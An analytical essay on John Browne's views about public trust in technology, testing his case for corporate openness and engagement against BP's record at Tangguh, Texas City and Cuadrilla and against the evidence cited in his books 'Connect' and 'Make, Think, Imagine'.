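# John Browne on public trust in technology and how engineers should answer critics

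## What Browne learned about distrust in oil and gas, 1995 to 2014

John Browne, Lord Browne of Madingley, is a British engineer and businessman who was chief executive of the oil company BP from 1995 to 2007. He joined the company in 1966, was president of the Royal Academy of Engineering from 2006 to 2011, and has since invested in renewable energy, oil and gas, and, more recently, artificial intelligence. According to the Bennett School's *Lord John Browne*, a Cambridge University biography, he chairs the AI company Avathon and co-chairs the council that advises the British prime minister on science. He argues that fear and lost trust can stop inventions that would do a great deal of good. He says engineers and companies bring some of the distrust on themselves, and should answer it with openness, early contact with the people affected, and regulation in proportion to the risk.

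In a lecture to energy lawyers, *Resources, Rights and Responsibilities* (2015), Browne said that suspicion of business adds hidden costs in the short run and can threaten an industry's existence in the long run. He cited surveys in which barely half of people worldwide, and fewer than a third in Britain, trusted energy companies to do the right thing. He attributed part of this distrust to new technology, since people understandably worry more about catastrophe as companies drill in the Arctic and in ultra-deep water. He also blamed a history of bad practice, and his own career includes examples of both causes.

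### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a company, profession or technology that they cannot check for themselves. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. People sometimes trust a con artist, or distrust an honest firm because they hate its industry.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that people need trust exactly where they have no proof or guarantee, and that the sensible aim is to place it carefully. She found little evidence that British institutions had become less trustworthy, which would have made growing mistrust reasonable, and not much evidence that people actually trusted them less. For example, people told pollsters that they distrusted the drug companies but kept taking the medicines.

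She made an exception for public harms, and it matters a good deal for oil and gas. Someone who doubts the tap water can buy bottled water, but nobody can opt out of a public harm. When people have no choice, carrying on as before is poor evidence of whether they trust, and what they say is the only evidence left. People who live beside a gas plant or a drilling site are mostly in that position.

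O'Neill also doubted that more audits and targets would restore trust. Governments had imposed them on schools, hospitals and police forces, yet reports of mistrust had grown. She thought these controls often rewarded whatever was easiest to measure and pulled professionals away from their real work. Both of her points matter when testing Browne's advice, because a company can win people over without being safe, and may publish many figures but choose the wrong ones.

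### Colombia, West Papua and Angola

Browne first learned how not to deal with the public in Colombia. In McKinsey's *How companies succeed through radical engagement*, an interview about his later book *Connect*, he recalled that guerrillas heavily controlled the area where BP was working, and that the company went wrong from the beginning. BP's managers thought they didn't need to take environmental regulations very seriously because no law seemed to operate there. The area was dangerous, so they built everything they needed behind rows of barbed wire and high fences. They then found that they couldn't talk to anyone outside, which created an "us and them" situation almost immediately.

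The journalist Michael Gillard, who had reported on the Colombian oil fields in the 1990s, recalled more serious conduct in *BP In West Papua* (2018). According to Gillard, BP worked with private contractors who had served in the British special forces, and it funded the Colombian security forces and shared intelligence with them while those forces were crushing peaceful opposition around the fields. If that is right, the barbed wire was the lesser problem, and Browne's version of the lesson is mild.

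Browne contrasts Colombia with West Papua, which he considers a success. BP was developing a gas field and liquefaction plant there called Tangguh. The region is poor and remote, many of its people reject Indonesian rule, and the army has a long record of violence. In 2002 Browne set up an advisory panel of outsiders to provide independent scrutiny. He told McKinsey that he asked the panel to appraise BP's conduct and report publicly without showing the company the results first, and that over time both sides came to trust the panel.

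George Mitchell, a former majority leader of the US Senate, chaired the first panel. The other members were Lord Hannay, a retired British diplomat, Sabam Siagian, a former Indonesian ambassador, and the Reverend Herman Saud, the only Papuan. BP paid them, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oil giant gets Indonesia warning* notes, but they still warned the company against relying on the Indonesian military. Down to Earth's *Tangguh* (2005), an article in a campaign group's newsletter, is mostly critical of the panel, but it records the members' impatience with BP for not answering earlier complaints. These included rising tension on the north shore of the bay, where villagers saw most of the benefits going to the south. In the panel's *Fourth Report on Tangguh LNG Project* (2006), the members still found tensions and unrealistic hopes, along with "increasing consensus".

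A second panel, under another former Senate leader, Tom Daschle, took over in 2011. Its *Report on Operations and Tangguh Expansion Project* (2017) praised BP's environmental record, community health programme and relations with local people, but reported that many old disputes remained unresolved. Housing and electricity for the north shore were years late, partly because of deadlock in local government. The Papuan share of the workforce had stuck at about 54 per cent, and indigenous Papuans held very few of the skilled or supervisory jobs. The members called the community's trust "hard-won" and warned that some people were losing patience.

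The arrangement for the 2017 report was looser than the one Browne describes. The members planned to publish it together with BP's responses, so BP read the findings before the public did. This need not have softened the findings, since the members insisted that they had full access and that the conclusions were theirs alone.

Outsiders criticised the panel much more harshly than the panel criticised BP. In December 2004 three hundred organisations and individuals asked Browne to withhold final approval for the project until BP had dealt with their concerns about human rights. One signatory, John O'Reilly, a former vice-president of BP Indonesia, told a London meeting that BP would be guilty of "the complicity of silence" if it stood by during abuses elsewhere in Papua. Down to Earth also cited a local researcher for an Indonesian mining-advocacy network, who found that nobody gave the panel's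 reports to the villages and that villagers took its members for another BP team that asked questions and left.

Thirteen years later Gillard, who went to Bintuni Bay undercover, objected that the members visited for little more than a week and relied on BP's statistics. He also noticed that they had cautioned BP in 2015 against sharing intelligence with the security forces, then urged it in 2017 to share more. Lord Hannay himself called the slow development of the two shores "depressing", while BP said it was proud of its record. The dispute continues. In September 2025 a coalition of campaign groups criticised the plant's expansion, and two of them demanded that investment banks halt funding, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

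Gillard's article is openly hostile and contains slips (he counts the panel's counsel as a member), but some of its most damaging passages come straight from the panel's published reports. Publishing embarrassing facts that BP's opponents could use was probably the best thing about Browne's panel. It could not settle the dispute, because it judged BP against its promises on jobs, houses and security. Its candour about late housing did not address many critics' more basic question of whether BP should be in West Papua at all while the army ran it.

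In Angola, Browne learned that openness can also be risky for whoever goes first. Campaigners accused BP of paying large sums to a government at war without asking where the money went. When BP decided to publish what it paid, the Angolan president threatened to expel the company. The other oil companies, Browne recalled in the 2015 lecture, kept to their confidentiality clauses. BP then worked with governments, campaigners and rival companies to create the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a common standard for disclosing such payments. By early 2015, almost fifty governments and about a hundred companies had signed up. This is the clearest case from his BP years, I suspect because outsiders can check payments, unlike promises.

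### The 1997 Stanford speech

Browne had already broken with his industry in 1997, when he acknowledged in a speech at Stanford University that there was a "discernible human influence on the climate" and said that the time for action had come. Most oil companies were then lobbying against environmental rules and questioning the science. Browne promised that BP would control its own emissions, pay for research, invest in alternative fuels and join the debate on policy, as Murray (2022) recounts in *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action 25 Years Ago*.

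He argued for precaution, saying that people should start thinking about policy once nobody could rule out a link between greenhouse gases and climate, and that waiting for conclusive proof would take too long. That standard of evidence is relevant to his later comments on fracking.

According to Browne, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US lobby, accused BP of having "left the church". He has told the story often, for instance in *A fractured future* (2013), a speech at the London School of Economics. Other chief executives asked whether he had lost the plot, and some environmental groups called his earlier speech greenwash. Several groups changed their minds after watching what BP did. By 2001, the company had cut its emissions to 10 per cent below their 1990 level.

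A quarter of a century later, Murray asked Browne what he would change. Browne said he would have insisted on targets and regular external audits of the results. In O'Neill's terms, he had used the speech to ask for trust without giving outsiders enough means to judge whether BP deserved it.

### Texas City

BP's safety record under Browne is the strongest reason to doubt what he says about public trust in technology. On 23 March 2005, workers at the company's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. A valve that should have drained liquid from a tall tower stayed shut for more than three hours. The normal level in the tower was six and a half feet, but the liquid reached 158 feet while a faulty instrument showed it below nine feet and falling. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid then shot out of a vent stack in under two minutes, and an idling pickup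 truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated.

The Chemical Safety Board traced the Texas City accident to failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation". Shortly after BP acquired the refinery in 1999, Browne, BP's group chief executive, ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending across its refineries. The area that later exploded went from two control-room operators to one, and in 2003 managers gave that operator a third unit to watch. Executives in London saw a series of audits, starting in 2002, that warned of serious problems. In 2004 executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25 per cent. The site's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

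At the board's urging, BP also paid for an independent review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel let BP check the facts but kept control of the text. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) concluded that BP had concentrated on personal safety and neglected process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP's executives watched injury rates, which are easy to count and mostly reflect slips, falls and car accidents, while the risk of a large explosion grew. O'Neill had warned about a similar problem.

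Ellis (2007) reported in *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* that the Baker panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, whereas the federal board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The two findings can be reconciled. The federal investigators said that executives cut budgets without assessing the effect on safety, and such cuts can kill people even if nobody intends harm.

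The Baker panel singled Browne out, writing that BP's American refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown the same leadership on process safety as he had on climate. Foley (2007) reported in *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses* that Browne accepted a "moral responsibility" for the failings but denied that his early retirement had anything to do with the panel's report. Years later, he said in Climate One's *John Browne* that he had been there when the last body was recovered, and that he "did not flinch" from saying BP was fully accountable.

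*Management Today* named Browne its "Most Admired CEO" from 1999 to 2002, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Lord Browne of Madingley FREng FRS*. In those same years, BP made the cuts and received the first warnings. The overlap suggests that reputation is an unreliable guide to conduct, since BP was widely trusted but did not deserve that trust at Texas City.

Browne's usual remedy, better engagement with the wider society, does not fit the Texas City case either. In the 2015 lecture he said that when he failed, it was usually because he had engaged badly with society. At Texas City, BP already employed the people who understood the danger, or had hired them to look, and they had written it down. In the same lecture Browne put the study of failure first among the things business leaders should do, but the published extract does not mention the refinery.

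### Shale gas and "misplaced fear and dread"

After BP, Browne became chairman of Cuadrilla, a company exploring for shale gas in Lancashire. Drillers release this gas by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which they pump water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure to crack it. Browne was chairman when he gave the London speech in November 2013, and still was in April 2014, when he returned to Stanford and made much the same case.

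Browne told the students, in remarks edited by Petersen (2014), that burning gas in a power station emits half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal. Replacing coal with gas had already helped to reduce American emissions, he said, and could do the same in Europe, China and India, provided that wells leaked very little methane. But "misplaced fear and dread" threatened to prevent the switch. He argued that people dwell on the possible catastrophe and neglect the evidence, and that there were no known cases in which the fracturing process had directly contaminated groundwater. In London he had made a similar point about nuclear power, which people dreaded even though, by his figures, coal had killed about twelve times as many people per unit of energy in the developing world.

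Browne recommended disclosure and local engagement. Cuadrilla published full details of its fracturing fluid, which he described as water, sand, salt and one non-toxic chemical also found in children's toys. A student objected that the industry's own disasters had set it up to lose the argument. Browne partly agreed, saying that the industry had to prove itself every day and that oil companies tended to be very secretive.

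Browne had a direct financial interest in fracking. He left Cuadrilla in March 2015 to head L1 Energy, an oil and gas firm backed by the Russian billionaire Mikhail Fridman, according to DeSmog's *Cuadrilla Chair Lord Browne Leaves Fracking Firm To Join Russian Oligarch's Oil Company* (2015). Cuadrilla (2015) announced his successor on 15 April. In The Open University's *Lord John Browne* (2015), he confirmed that he still held shares in Cuadrilla. While chairman, he had also held a post in the British government's Cabinet Office, and campaigners started a petition over the conflict of interest, *We call on Lord Browne to resign from his position in the Cabinet Office*.

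Browne may have been right that fears about groundwater were misplaced, but he worded his claim narrowly. Contamination "as a direct result" of fracturing excludes leaks from a badly sealed well and spills at the surface, a distinction that would not matter to a neighbour whose water was spoiled. He was less sure about methane than his speeches suggest, and the climate case for shale gas depends on how much of it escapes. In the Open University interview, he accepted that studies disagreed about the amount but maintained that good operators could contain it.

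The petitioners also pointed to two earthquakes in Lancashire in 2011, which they blamed on test drilling. Neither the London speech nor the Stanford one, as published, mentions them. A resident who had felt the ground move could read Cuadrilla's whole list of chemicals and find nothing about earthquakes. In 1997 Browne had said of carbon dioxide that a serious possibility is reason enough to act before anyone has proof, and the opponents of fracking were applying the same rule to wells.

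DeSmog's *Who is Cuadrilla's New Chairman, Roy Franklin?* (2015) reported that the decision on Cuadrilla's planning application in Lancashire was delayed again in April 2015. It also reported Greenpeace's claim that more than a third of local voters were less inclined to support candidates who backed fracking. One figure from a campaign group cannot show how opinion was changing, but it does suggest that backing fracking was still a political risk after several years of exploration by a company that advertised its openness. Britain never had a working shale industry, so it is unknown whether people would have grown used to one. A moratorium on fracking in England began in 2019.

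By June of that year Browne himself had given up on fracking in Britain. Left Foot Forward's *Fracking in the UK doesn't make much sense, says former fracking company boss* (2019) reprinted his remarks to the *Guardian* that it had been a test to see whether it worked and that "we probably don't need to do it". He was not conceding that the fears had been right. But if Britain did not need the gas, the country lost very little when people kept Cuadrilla out of their fields.

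## "Connect", 2015: the case for engaging with society before a crisis

Browne drew general lessons from these experiences in *Connect*, published in Britain in 2015 and in the United States in 2016. Browne, Nuttall and Stadlen (2016) argue that a company should deal openly with its neighbours, critics and regulators all the time, as part of running the business, starting long before a crisis. Robin Nuttall is a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, and Tommy Stadlen is a technology entrepreneur who once worked there. They added McKinsey's surveys and estimates to an argument Browne had until then made mostly from experience.

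The book opens in a Texas hotel lobby in May 2010, where a row of televisions showed oil from BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Browne writes that for a second he felt relieved to be out of the job. His first chapter, "The Nothing New", argues that hostility to business is as old as business itself, and the book's examples run from ancient China to the Homestead Strike at Andrew Carnegie's steelworks. At a round table held by the magazine Prospect in October 2015, he said that some people will always be hostile, but that it becomes a problem when they approach a majority, as they did with banks after the crash of 2008. According to a BBC report on the launch, archived by News Sniffer, he warned that the hatred business generates could hold back global development.

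Browne criticises both of the usual guides for executives. He calls shareholder value, the idea of running a company to enrich its owners, "fundamentally incomplete". It takes too little account of how long profits can last once governments and the public turn against the company. He says corporate social responsibility (CSR), a programme of social and environmental good works, has become a "sticking plaster". He repeats a remark by Howard Davies, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, about doing business all week and thinking about CSR for half an hour on Friday afternoon.

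Browne and Nuttall had already explained what was wrong with CSR in McKinsey's 2013 article *Beyond corporate social responsibility*. A head-office CSR team needs money from production and marketing, and they argue over who pays and who gets the credit. The team knows less about local people than managers on the spot do. It mostly guards the company's reputation, sometimes as cover for irresponsible behaviour elsewhere, and because it has little to do with how the company makes money, it rarely survives a change of management or a round of cuts. In Chief Executive's *Radical Engagement*, Browne noted that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had an excellent CSR record. He also admitted that he had been an early champion of CSR at BP.

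### Radical engagement

In place of CSR, Browne proposes radical engagement, which means continuous and open dealing with everyone whom the company affects, as part of its strategy and even where it is uncomfortable. He gave the Prospect meeting four principles:

1. Companies do well when they understand the world around them and their place in it. Browne thinks executives often imagine that they control the world, when the world controls them.
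2. They should explain their whole contribution to society, which executives tend to neglect because they are absorbed in quarterly results.
3. Social responsibility should be part of a business's performance contract, so that the company judges managers on it.
4. They should keep talking to people when nothing is wrong.

The performance contract has the most effect on managers, who can otherwise talk about purpose for years without changing anything. But it only works if the company measures the right thing, which BP failed to do before Texas City.

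Stadlen told McKinsey that a company should lead its industry on one or two issues at the heart of its business and meet the basic standards on the rest. Nuttall wanted at least 40 per cent of the people in corporate and government affairs to have run operations, and wanted companies to rotate their most able staff through the department. The authors' favourite example is Unilever, which planned to double its size while improving the health of a billion people. According to Pro Bono Australia's *Time to Replace CSR?* (2016), Browne liked the plan because each goal was tied to the core business, such as improving hygiene, which saves lives and also increases soap sales.

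"Connect" also argues that reputation results from what a company is, so a press office cannot manage it. Reputation can take a long time to reflect what the company is, as Browne's awards in the years before the explosion show.

Finally, a company should publish what its critics ask to see. Nuttall's example was a drug company that put all its research on the web after a regulator raised doubts about one of its medicines. He said this restored the company's credibility with the regulator and with consumers. In London Business School's *The leaders behind CSR's disconnect*, he identified the company as AstraZeneca. He did not name the drug, but the story fits Crestor, a cholesterol medicine whose history is less flattering than his account.

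AstraZeneca put the Crestor trial data online in October 2004. Suber (2004), in *More on OA to drug trial data*, commended the company but noted that it had used its own website, not the central non-profit database medical editors had asked for. In November a safety officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Senate that Crestor was one of five drugs that needed a serious look. AstraZeneca responded by claiming in newspaper advertisements that the FDA had confidence in the drug. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks AstraZeneca To Pull Crestor Ad Because of Misleading Claims*, the FDA called the safety claims "false or misleading" and told the company to stop. AstraZeneca stood by the advertisements, but Crestor's share of new prescriptions in its class had fallen by 22 per cent since the hearing.

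The following March the FDA found that Crestor was no more toxic to muscles than its rivals and refused a petition to withdraw it, as BioCentury's *FDA denies request to pull Crestor* (2005) reported. So the drug seems to have deserved more trust than it got that winter. If this is the case Nuttall had in mind, publishing the data did not prevent the loss of trust, and the company soon undid some of the benefit of publishing by overstating its regulator's support.

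### Where the numbers come from

Browne and his co-authors use "value at stake" for the share of a company's value that hostile governments or publics could destroy. Browne told McKinsey that it was about 30 per cent in any company. In Chief Executive, they applied the 30 per cent to earnings and said that it depended on relations with outsiders such as regulators and campaign groups. The American publisher's description of their book goes further, valuing "radical connection" itself at 30 per cent of earnings, which suggests that a company could gain the whole amount by engaging.

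The figure probably comes from McKinsey Quarterly's *Organizing the government-affairs function for impact*, an article about the company departments that deal with governments. It estimates that government and regulatory intervention put about 30 per cent of earnings at stake in most industries, and more than 50 per cent in banking. The estimate measures how exposed earnings are to intervention. A water company whose prices a regulator sets has a great deal at stake however well it behaves, and the regulator can raise its profits as well as cut them. Better engagement might save some of the 30 per cent, but the estimate doesn't show how much. Executives seem to have expected smaller effects. In McKinsey's survey *How business interacts with government*, only 34 per cent expected an effect of 10 per cent or more in either direction.

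Nuttall's other figure was that companies which engage well with their stakeholders gain about 2 per cent a year in extra stock-market performance. That compounds to about 22 per cent over ten years, hence the book's claim of 20 per cent. The source of the 2 per cent is hard to trace. In Chief Executive, the authors credit the same 20 per cent to companies with the most engaged *employees*, which suggests that it came from research on how companies treat their staff.

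Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School who discussed the book with Browne and Nuttall, has done research of that kind. He compared the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" with similar companies and found that they did better by 2.3 to 3.8 per cent a year over 28 years, depending on the comparison, according to ThinkAdvisor's *High Employee Satisfaction Linked to Better Corporate Earnings* (2019). The Enterprise Engagement Alliance reported that a 2024 study found British companies on similar lists had also beaten the stock market between 2001 and 2023. Edmans thinks that good treatment leads to good performance and not the other way round. That may well be right, but happy employees can work harder and stay longer. A villager in Bintuni Bay can't do either for BP, so any return on engaging with the village has to come in some other way.

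Ioannis Ioannou, also at London Business School, studied a broader range of conduct. He and colleagues at Harvard compared 90 American companies they classed as highly sustainable with 90 they did not, and the sustainable ones did much better over 18 years. According to London Business School, those companies engaged more with stakeholders but also had different governance, fuller reporting and more long-term investors. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of engagement.

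The surveys are better evidence about executives than about engagement. In the *Connect* survey, 89 per cent agreed that companies have a moral responsibility to go beyond the law on social and environmental issues, which is easy to say. Only 21 per cent of chief executives thought their organisations had the skills to manage outside relations. A later survey, McKinsey's *How to reinvent the external-affairs function*, appears to support the book. Among executives whose companies engaged actively with governments and regulators, 27 per cent reported frequent success, against 8 per cent of the rest.

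But "success" there means shaping policy and regulation, by the executives' own account. A company can influence government policy even if people near its factory distrust it. Paul Otellini, who ran Intel, told the authors that he ended up going to Washington twelve times a year when politicians and regulators began asking antitrust questions, which many people would call lobbying.

News broke in September 2015, just as the book came out, that Volkswagen had cheated in American emissions tests, and its shares fell by about 30 per cent. This seemed to confirm Browne's theory. At the Prospect round table he called it an interesting observation and said he did not mean it as a perfect validation. He was less careful in London Business School's *Is CSR dead?*, where he said the shares had fallen by 30 per cent "rather magically".

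The match proves very little, because the 30 per cent is a rough average across industries and a single company can hit it by chance. Investors were also pricing in fines, recalls and lawsuits, which would have followed the fraud however well Volkswagen had engaged with the public beforehand.

### Gold mines

The most direct evidence that outsiders' goodwill affects a company's value comes from gold mining. Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey (2014) chose the industry because an analyst can estimate what a mine should be worth from the amount of gold, its price and the cost of extraction. Buyers cannot tell one company's gold from another's, so any financial benefit from local support has to come from getting permits and keeping work on schedule. Their paper, *Spinning Gold*, a study of 26 mines in 20 countries, covers 1993 to 2008. The mines belonged to 19 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange.

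They collected press reports on the mines and coded more than 50,000 events by who did what to whom, with scores from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for the closest cooperation. They then averaged the scores for each mine over two years, giving less weight to older reports, and used the result as a guide to the chance that the mine would go ahead on schedule. In simplified form, their model is:

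market value = a + b × (value of the gold × chance of extracting it on schedule)

Here *b* is what investors pay for each expected dollar of gold. It should be close to 1 if the model has captured their worries. With no adjustment for risk, investors paid about 28 cents per dollar. Adjusting for relations with stakeholders raised the figure to 52 cents, and also adjusting for the country's political risk raised it to between 63 and 86 cents. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Mining for Stakeholder Cooperation*, Henisz wrote that good relations were worth twice as much as the gold.

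These figures are less impressive than they look. Multiplying the value of the gold by any probability below one raises the amount investors appear to pay for each remaining dollar of it, even if the probability is meaningless. Giving every mine a fifty-fifty chance would have turned 28 cents into 56. The results were also similar when the study counted only the companies' business partners and left out officials, villagers and campaigners, which is odd if investors are paying for the neighbours' goodwill.

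The checks on timing are more persuasive. A higher market value did not predict better relations later, which counts against the idea that rich companies buy goodwill. Future changes in relations also did not predict current market value. Even so, a competent company may both maintain good relations and mine on schedule. A government order to suspend a mine would also count as conflict in press reports and directly lower the share price.

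A bigger gap for Browne's purposes is that Henisz and colleagues measured how well companies and outsiders got on, but did not test which kinds of engagement had brought that about. Some mines may be popular because the town wants the jobs. In a companion paper, Dorobantu, Henisz and Nartey argue that goodwill built in normal times protects a company's value when critics attack, much like the "reservoir of goodwill" that Browne describes. The same team wrote it, so it is not an independent replication. Henisz has also written for McKinsey with Nuttall, according to an MBA Depot listing.

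Gold mines are an extreme case because they can't be moved. The authors expect the same effect wherever a company spends heavily at the start and waits years for a return, though they accept that its size will vary enormously. Tangguh fits that description well.

### When engagement does not pay

Leavy, a professor of strategy in Dublin who interviewed Browne, called the book timely and valuable. He linked it to Michael Porter and Mark Kramer's idea of "shared value", in which companies profit by solving social problems. Some other endorsements came from less detached readers, including George Mitchell, who had chaired BP's panel at Tangguh, and Howard Davies, the source of the Friday-afternoon joke.

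In Resurgence's *Still spinning*, the journalist Russell Warfield found the attack on CSR persuasive but thought that Browne's record contradicted it. BP's main business remained oil and gas, and Warfield saw the cut in emissions from its own operations as the sort of distraction that the book condemns. He also quoted Browne's defence of the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", that it "was never meant to be literal". The criticism is fair by the book's own standard, because the book says a company should lead on an issue central to its business, which for an oil company is the oil it sells.

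Warfield also objected to the book's faith that markets can meet all of society's needs. If a company engages with people because it is profitable, it has no reason to do so when it isn't. *Connect* answers this objection by taking a longer view. Browne and Nuttall argued in their 2013 article for McKinsey that a company creates lasting value for shareholders only by creating value for society, and that fooling a regulator once will probably backfire the next time they meet. This argument works best when the other side can retaliate, and offers much less to people who are too poor or too few to threaten anyone's profits.

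Browne and Nuttall wrote in the same article that a company with the law on its side may gain nothing by compromising with a regulator, and may do best to turn activists away if the wider public would find their demands absurd. They quoted a former food-company boss who warned that some people who consider themselves stakeholders might not be. A Papuan who wants BP to leave could easily be counted among them. Yet Browne has also said that engagement is not radical enough if it feels comfortable, and that it should happen on other people's terms. A company cannot engage on its critics' terms if it chooses which critics to hear by their effect on profits. The moral duty that 89 per cent of executives accepted would cover the Papuan, but the book's figures on share prices give a company no reason to honour that duty when doing so loses money.

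### Technology companies

Nuttall and Stadlen thought that technology companies had a great deal at stake too. Nuttall told McKinsey that governments had begun to scrutinise industries that had previously seemed free of regulation, and that the spread of "big data" was causing huge concern about privacy. Stadlen said that Uber's $60 billion valuation depended on winning political arguments city by city, and that Airbnb had to find its way through rules not designed for its kind of business. The comparison with mining holds up best here, because a city can ban Uber much as a government can withhold a mine's permit, though Uber can still operate elsewhere.

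Stadlen also said that driverless cars and robotic surgery would save millions of lives, but that technology leaders needed to think about how they explained their contribution and to "acknowledge and deal with the very real fears" people have. At London Business School he said more specifically that people fear the power to do harm that technology gives companies, and he gave artificial intelligence and Uber's effect on work as examples.

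Browne did not say how companies should respond to a fear that is correct. Better communication can help a patient who overestimates the danger of a surgical robot, but a taxi driver who correctly expected to lose fares to Uber would still have lost them after hearing more about the technology's benefits.

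## "Make, Think, Imagine", 2019: why people fear technology and what engineers should do

In *Make, Think, Imagine* (2019), Browne moved from companies and their critics to the broader question of why people fear new technology. He and a research colleague, the neuroscientist and science writer Ben Martynoga, drew on the views of scores of engineers, architects and scientists. In a radio interview, Bloomberg's *Lord Browne Discusses the Equilibrium of Engineering* (2019), Browne said he had kept to fields he had been involved in. He therefore wrote little about food and farming, which is a pity, because genetically modified crops are probably the best-known case of Europeans turning against a technology.

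Browne sets out his general argument in the opening chapter, "Progress". Engineering turns discoveries into things people can use, and he credits it with most of the improvement in human life since the stone axe. But every invention has unintended consequences. Kirkus Reviews' *Make, Think, Imagine* (2019) quotes his line that progress "is not delivered with an instruction manual". When engineers neglect those consequences, people suffer and the public reacts fiercely.

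Browne thinks this reaction then spreads from the product that caused it to technology in general. The news reports disasters but rarely slow improvements. People also feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Populist politicians exploit the fear. Browne concludes that everyone will be worse off if distrust slows innovation.

In *Engineers achieve great things*, an article for Australian engineers, Browne (2019) gave examples of how the same technology can do both good and harm. More than 25 million Kenyans were using M-Pesa, a text-message payment service, to move the equivalent of half the country's GDP every year. The same growth in connectivity had also eroded privacy and given people new ways to interfere with elections. Drones that carry medicine to disaster zones could also carry explosives and search for a particular face.

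The step from anger at one product to distrust of all technology is the weakest part of the argument. In 2018 well over 80 per cent of British people told the polling company Ipsos that they trusted engineers to tell the truth, while about a third said the same of business leaders. That looks more like distrust of companies than of engineering. Loss aversion can explain why people might exaggerate a danger, but it can't show that they have done so in any given case. Browne himself says that engineers tend to underestimate dangers because they concentrate on the benefits of what they build.

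Reviewers disagreed about how seriously Browne had taken the harms of technology. Kirkus called the book a thoughtful analysis. The science writer Brian Clegg gave it three stars in a review for Popular Science Books. He thought its message was important enough for politicians to read but would have fitted into an article. Clegg found that Browne discussed the damage in places, such as the parts on energy and artificial intelligence, but that the book was more often a "paean" to engineering.

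### MMR and Facebook

Browne's example of a harmful fear is the scare over MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on twelve children in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and Wakefield suggested that the vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, and a journalist discovered that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Meanwhile, the share of English two-year-olds given the vaccine had dropped from about 92 to 80 per cent, and by 2008 measles was circulating continuously in Britain again.

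The fear was unfounded and it hurt children, as Browne says. But many of the frightened parents still trusted experts. They believed a doctor who had published in the *Lancet*, and they had no easy way to find out that he did not deserve their trust.

Browne uses Facebook in 2018 as his example of a company that had earned distrust. That March, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of Facebook users. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Most were affected only because a friend had taken a personality quiz. Facebook had known for more than two years and had not told them.

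Browne compares Facebook with Standard Oil, the American monopoly whose secret deals with the railways the journalist Ida Tarbell exposed between 1902 and 1904. Tarbell had a grudge because her father was one of the small oil producers Standard had squeezed, but her criticism was right. The comparison does little to support Browne's case for engagement, because the Supreme Court broke Standard Oil up in 1911 and the company never won the public back by listening to it. One of the pieces, Standard Oil of Indiana, later became part of BP under Browne.

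Facebook has so far faced milder consequences. American regulators fined it $5 billion in 2019, but in November 2025 a judge rejected the government's case for breaking up its parent company, Meta. Its users didn't punish it either. The number of monthly users grew by about 9 per cent during 2018, probably because anyone who leaves Facebook loses their connection there to everyone who stays.

### What Browne asks of engineers

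Browne wants engineers to think through the bad outcomes of an invention before they release it. In the Australian article he wrote that this takes courage, and that engineers who want the credit must also accept the responsibility. He borrowed the point about responsibility from Tim Cook, the head of Apple, who had blamed the growing dislike of "big tech" on companies that wanted only the credit. Browne told Bloomberg that an engineer should stop and ask "should I do it?" rather than build something merely because it is possible. He made boards and leaders responsible for ensuring that somebody asks this question.

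He also wants engineers to involve a much wider range of people, who will notice problems that a narrow team would miss. The Spectator Australia's reviewer enjoyed the book but complained in *Towards a technological utopia* (2019) that almost everyone Browne had consulted was white and western, and called the lack of Chinese, Japanese and Korean engineers a "near-fatal flaw". Browne was then chairman of a Chinese company's British subsidiary, which makes the omission odd.

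Browne says engineers should test each complaint "with compassion and care" and explain risks and benefits through people the public already trusts. For a vaccine, that would mean a family doctor rather than a drug company.

Browne accepts that some uses of technology need strict control, mainly citing face recognition. In The Guardian's *Ex-BP boss John Browne* (2019), he said that a technology from Stanford University could tell gay people from straight with 80 per cent probability, and that as a gay man he found this objectionable. The figure probably comes from a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, whose program picked out the gay man in 81 per cent of pairs of one gay and one straight man. Searching a crowd is harder, and most of the men the program flagged there from a single photograph would be straight. This inaccuracy would not make the program safe, because a police force that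 used it to hunt gay men would persecute many straight men as well.

Browne also told the *Guardian* that the West heavily controlled face recognition, whereas China used it to keep certain ethnic groups under control. He overstated the West's controls. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Browne was then chairman of the British arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, when he spoke to the *Guardian*. In December 2020, after he had left, the *Washington Post* reported that Huawei had tested software in 2018 that could raise an alarm when it recognised a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim people in western China. Huawei said it was only a test. There is no public sign that Browne knew about it.

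Finally, he wants engineers to repair the harm that engineering has done. Forbes India's interview with him, *The Solution To Big Tech Problems Is More Engineering, Not Less* (2019), took its title from this idea. Climate change is the case he knows best. In PBS's *Former CEO of BP John Browne on Solutions to Climate Change* (2019), he said that the world had wasted a quarter of a century. He said that engineers already had the technology to deal with carbon emissions, but that it cost too much because nobody had used it on a large scale. He wanted governments to tax carbon and return the money to the population.

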